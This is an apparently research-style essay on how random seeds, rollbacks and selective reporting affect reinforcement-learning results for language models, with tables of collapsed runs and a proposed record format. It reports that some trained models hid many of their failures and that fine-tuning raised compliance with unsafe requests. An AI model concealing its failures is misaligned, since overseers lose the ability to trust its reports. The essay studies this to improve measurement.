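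Complete runs varied more than the typical set of continuations. Across 20 runs with different seeds, disclosure ranged from 26% to 90% (standard deviation 18.5 points) and accuracy from 34% to 49% (standard deviation 4.7 points). The spread in disclosure grew from 6 points at step 15 to 14 at step 150, and the ranking of the runs at step 150 barely predicted their final ranking. A mid-run checkpoint therefore narrows the range of final behaviour but does not determine it. Accuracy and disclosure were uncorrelated across the 20 runs, so an accuracy test could not have identified the models that hid their failures.

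A rollback that restores the full state and draws new samples is the same operation as starting one of these continuations. If one continuation from run 2's step-150 checkpoint collapsed and the engineer kept the next, the recovered model might admit 11% of its failures or 88%, depending on the random numbers. The comparison is indirect, because the checkpoints in the experiment came from healthy runs and the settings stayed the same. A real recovery usually changes some settings, which could widen or narrow the spread.

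Adding a KL penalty could narrow the spread between continuations. The researchers trained ten models to step 150 with a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$ on failed responses in the correct format, then ran four continuations from each model with the penalty and four without it. Keeping the penalty cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 13.8 to 6.5 points and lowered accuracy by about 4 points. In another test, the penalty began only at the checkpoint, as it would if an engineer added it after a rollback. The spread fell by an estimated 40%, but the uncertainty range included no reduction. The penalty may have to be present from the start to make the behaviour repeatable.

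The large spread did not appear in every setup. Eight PPO runs gave disclosure rates from 67% to 81%, much closer together than the GRPO runs but still 3.6 times as variable as accuracy. Small tests on Gemma and Phi models, with three runs each, did not show the large variation. Three of the small Qwen models also ended up close together when trained to step 600, but this was because all of them had almost stopped admitting failure.

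### Which behaviours repeat across seeds

A control experiment in the same study suggests that behaviour varies more between seeds when training specifies it only weakly. Half of the models' training examples contained the phrase "Thanks for the question", with nothing in the prompt to indicate when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the models used the phrase in anywhere from 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the seed. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly.

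Other studies of reinforcement learning mostly fit this pattern, since the reward specifies accuracy and accuracy is reproducible across runs. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning projects with diagnostic tools. They ran three seeds with a reward for the final outcome alone and three with an additional reward for useful tool calls. Success rates on new tasks ranged from 46.8% to 48.8% with the outcome reward alone and from 68.0% to 69.2% with the additional reward. They evaluated the final checkpoint of every run, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a good checkpoint.

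In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained models to locate items on a computer screen, three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint differed by at most 0.9 points in accuracy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports equally small differences in average mathematics accuracy among three GRPO runs and among three runs of a PPO variant. Response length varies more between runs. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.5 points in accuracy, but 1,076 tokens in response length, about 12% of the average length.

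Supervised fine-tuning can show the reverse, with accuracy varying between seeds while the trained behavior stays the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and repeated the training with two more seeds. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Yet all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek. The training examples specified the language of the reasoning, but nothing rewarded accuracy directly. Part of the accuracy gap may come from formatting, because the lowest-scoring model left out the requested answer line in 41% of responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

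Safety can also vary between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on ordinary instructions that contained no safety-related questions. After four passes through the data, the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. This was the widest spread in the study, and some of it came from random sampling during the test. The direction of the effect was still reproducible, since fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful than the originals in every setup.

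The number of runs needed to compare two recipes depends on this variation. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ the difference to detect, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per recipe, for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per recipe and one of 3.2 points takes about 40. In the Countdown experiment, the formula gives about 5 runs to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy, but about 72 to detect a 10-point difference in failure disclosure. A team could therefore have good evidence that a repair preserved accuracy and almost none about its effect on honesty.

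Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. For the Greek models, the 95% interval for $\sigma$ ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. By the same calculation, a measured standard deviation of 1.0 from three seeds is compatible with a true value of about 6.

### A recipe that collapsed with one seed

The random seed can also determine whether a run collapses. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice, with different random initializations, using a reward that favoured short responses only when they were correct.

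| Step | Stable run: accuracy | Stable run: tokens per response | Collapsed run: accuracy | Collapsed run: tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% | 5,142 | 87.8% | 4,753 |
| 400 | 88.6% | 4,678 | 87.8% | 2,778 |
| 600 | 88.0% | 3,937 | 80.6% | 1,634 |
| 800 | 87.0% | 2,977 | 67.8% | 970 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% | 2,571 | 55.8% | 984 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% | 2,255 | 59.6% | 591 |

At step 400, the two runs had almost the same accuracy, but the second run's responses were already 41% shorter. An engineer who tracked only accuracy would have had no reason to intervene.

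One collapse in two runs gives little information about how often the recipe fails, since the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The result also weakens the paper's evidence that penalizing the length of wrong answers causes collapse. All three runs with such a penalty in the table of penalty strengths collapsed, but if the recipe fails half the time without one, three collapses in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. The run without the penalty began to fail at step 600, at least as early as any of the three. The paper's wider comparison of 11 rewards supports its explanation, but more seeds per reward would make the evidence stronger.

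Failure rates also depend on the definition of collapse. The paper's definition requires reasoning to fall below a threshold, such as 500 tokens, and accuracy to stay at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. But the paper marks the start of the collapse at step 600, when responses still averaged 1,634 tokens in total. A team that applied the threshold to total response length would date the collapse much later or not count it at all.

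### What disappears when only the survivors are reported

Suppose a team trains five models with the same recipe and different seeds, and two of them collapse.

| Run | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 60% | Stable |
| B | 59% | 58% | Stable |
| C | 63% | 62% | Stable |
| D | 57% | 21% | Collapsed |
| E | 60% | 14% | Collapsed |

The average final score across the five runs is 43%, and two of the runs (40%) failed. If the team reports only the final scores of the stable runs, the average is 60% and no run seems to have failed. Reporting the best checkpoint of all five runs also gives 60% and leaves out both collapses, even if every score is accurate. If the scores are noisy, choosing checkpoints by score inflates the result further.

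Reporting only the best checkpoint would also hide the collapse in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. The best accuracy among the checkpoints in its table was 88.6% in the stable run and 87.8% in the collapsed one, although the final scores were almost 25 points apart. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve language models, avoids this problem by reporting results for both the final and the selected checkpoints. With Claude Code as the agent, the final models averaged 58.7% in mathematics, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points over three seeds. The checkpoints with the best proxy scores averaged 61.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so selection made the process look slightly better and much more consistent.

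Rollback can hide failures even when a report includes every run. Suppose two of five runs, D and E, collapse, and the team rolls them back and both continuations succeed. The team can then truthfully say that all five runs finished. Reporting two collapses in seven attempts would also be misleading, because the two continuations started partway through training. The team should report that two of five fresh runs collapsed and that both continuations recovered.

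A small number of successes doesn't rule out a high failure rate. A recipe that collapses in 40% of runs would still complete three runs in a row 22% of the time, so most of the three-seed studies above could have missed a serious risk of collapse.

The record of a recovered run can also understate how much training it took. *AutoRL* distinguishes retained steps, which belong to the surviving line of checkpoints, from cumulative steps, which also include steps the system later discarded. The general-purpose agent in its comparison spent almost half of its steps repeating earlier ones, so a learning curve showing only retained steps would make that run look almost twice as efficient as it was.

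### Running the recipe without the engineer

A successful recovery shows that a team with certain tools and judgement produced a good model. The published settings may not be enough for another team to do the same, because they are usually the ones in force at the end of the run, and the model may have needed different ones earlier. For instance, a low learning rate adopted after a collapse might have made learning too slow at the start.

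*AutoRL* compared its supervised runs with runs that kept the original recipe. On the monitoring tests for the 4-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised run peaked at 31.3%, about ten points below the supervised one. This is evidence that supervision helped, but it doesn't show whether the final settings would have worked from step 0. *JustRL* kept its settings fixed for thousands of steps and reused them on a second model, which is more direct evidence that a recipe works without supervision.

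Researchers could test a recovered recipe by training several new seeds with the final settings, without intervening. They could also write down the engineers' decisions as a rule and apply it to new seeds. Copying the original timetable would not work, because a rollback at step 320 would be unnecessary in a run that is healthy at that point. Another team could apply the numerical rollback rule that Hu and colleagues used, but "roll back when the run looks unhealthy" is too vague, and a result that relies on it depends partly on the engineer's judgment.

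### What a usable record contains

A usable record lets a reader reconstruct how the final model was trained and estimate what would happen if the run were repeated. The entries in this table are invented examples.

| Part of the record | Example entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reward below 0.4 for ten steps, noticed at step 320 | Shows which kinds of policy the alarm removes |
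| State restored | Step 160: weights, Adam state, critic and data position, with a new sampling seed | Separates the effect of rollback from that of an optimizer reset |
| Settings changed | Learning rate cut from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, corrected answer checker kept | Shows what else could explain the recovery |
| Hardware and software | GPU type and number, software versions, grouping of each batch | Allows an exact replay |
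| Abandoned branches | Steps 161–320, with logs, sampled responses and test scores | Reveals failures and discarded training |
| Attempts | Two continuations collapsed before the third survived | Gives the failure rate from this checkpoint |
| Several continuations | Four more runs: accuracy 61–64%, failures admitted 35–80% | Shows how much the final behaviour depends on chance |

*AutoRL* already keeps much of the information needed to reproduce a recovered run in its records of parent runs, checkpoints and abandoned branches. The system also records each change and the step at which it took effect, after confirming that the training software loaded it. This confirmation matters because a setting in a configuration file may never have reached the run.

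Researchers can keep a record of abandoned branches without saving every checkpoint. Logs, test scores and a sample of responses take up far less space than a full checkpoint. The most useful weights to save are those from just before the rollback, because researchers can use them to run new behavioural tests on the policy that triggered the alarm.

Records of parent runs and checkpoints cover only the continuations that engineers ran, and a team that stops at the first success has only one surviving model to examine. To measure how much results vary by chance, the team has to run more continuations with the same settings and evaluate all of them, including any that collapse. The tests should cover behaviours that the reward doesn't specify, such as admitting failure and refusing harmful requests. From a checkpoint halfway through training, four continuations use as much compute as two complete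 runs and let the team estimate the standard deviation to within roughly 40%. Ten use as much as five complete runs and reduce that error to about 24%. A team without the compute for either can still state that its behavioural results come from a single continuation, so that readers don't mistake them for properties of the recipe.
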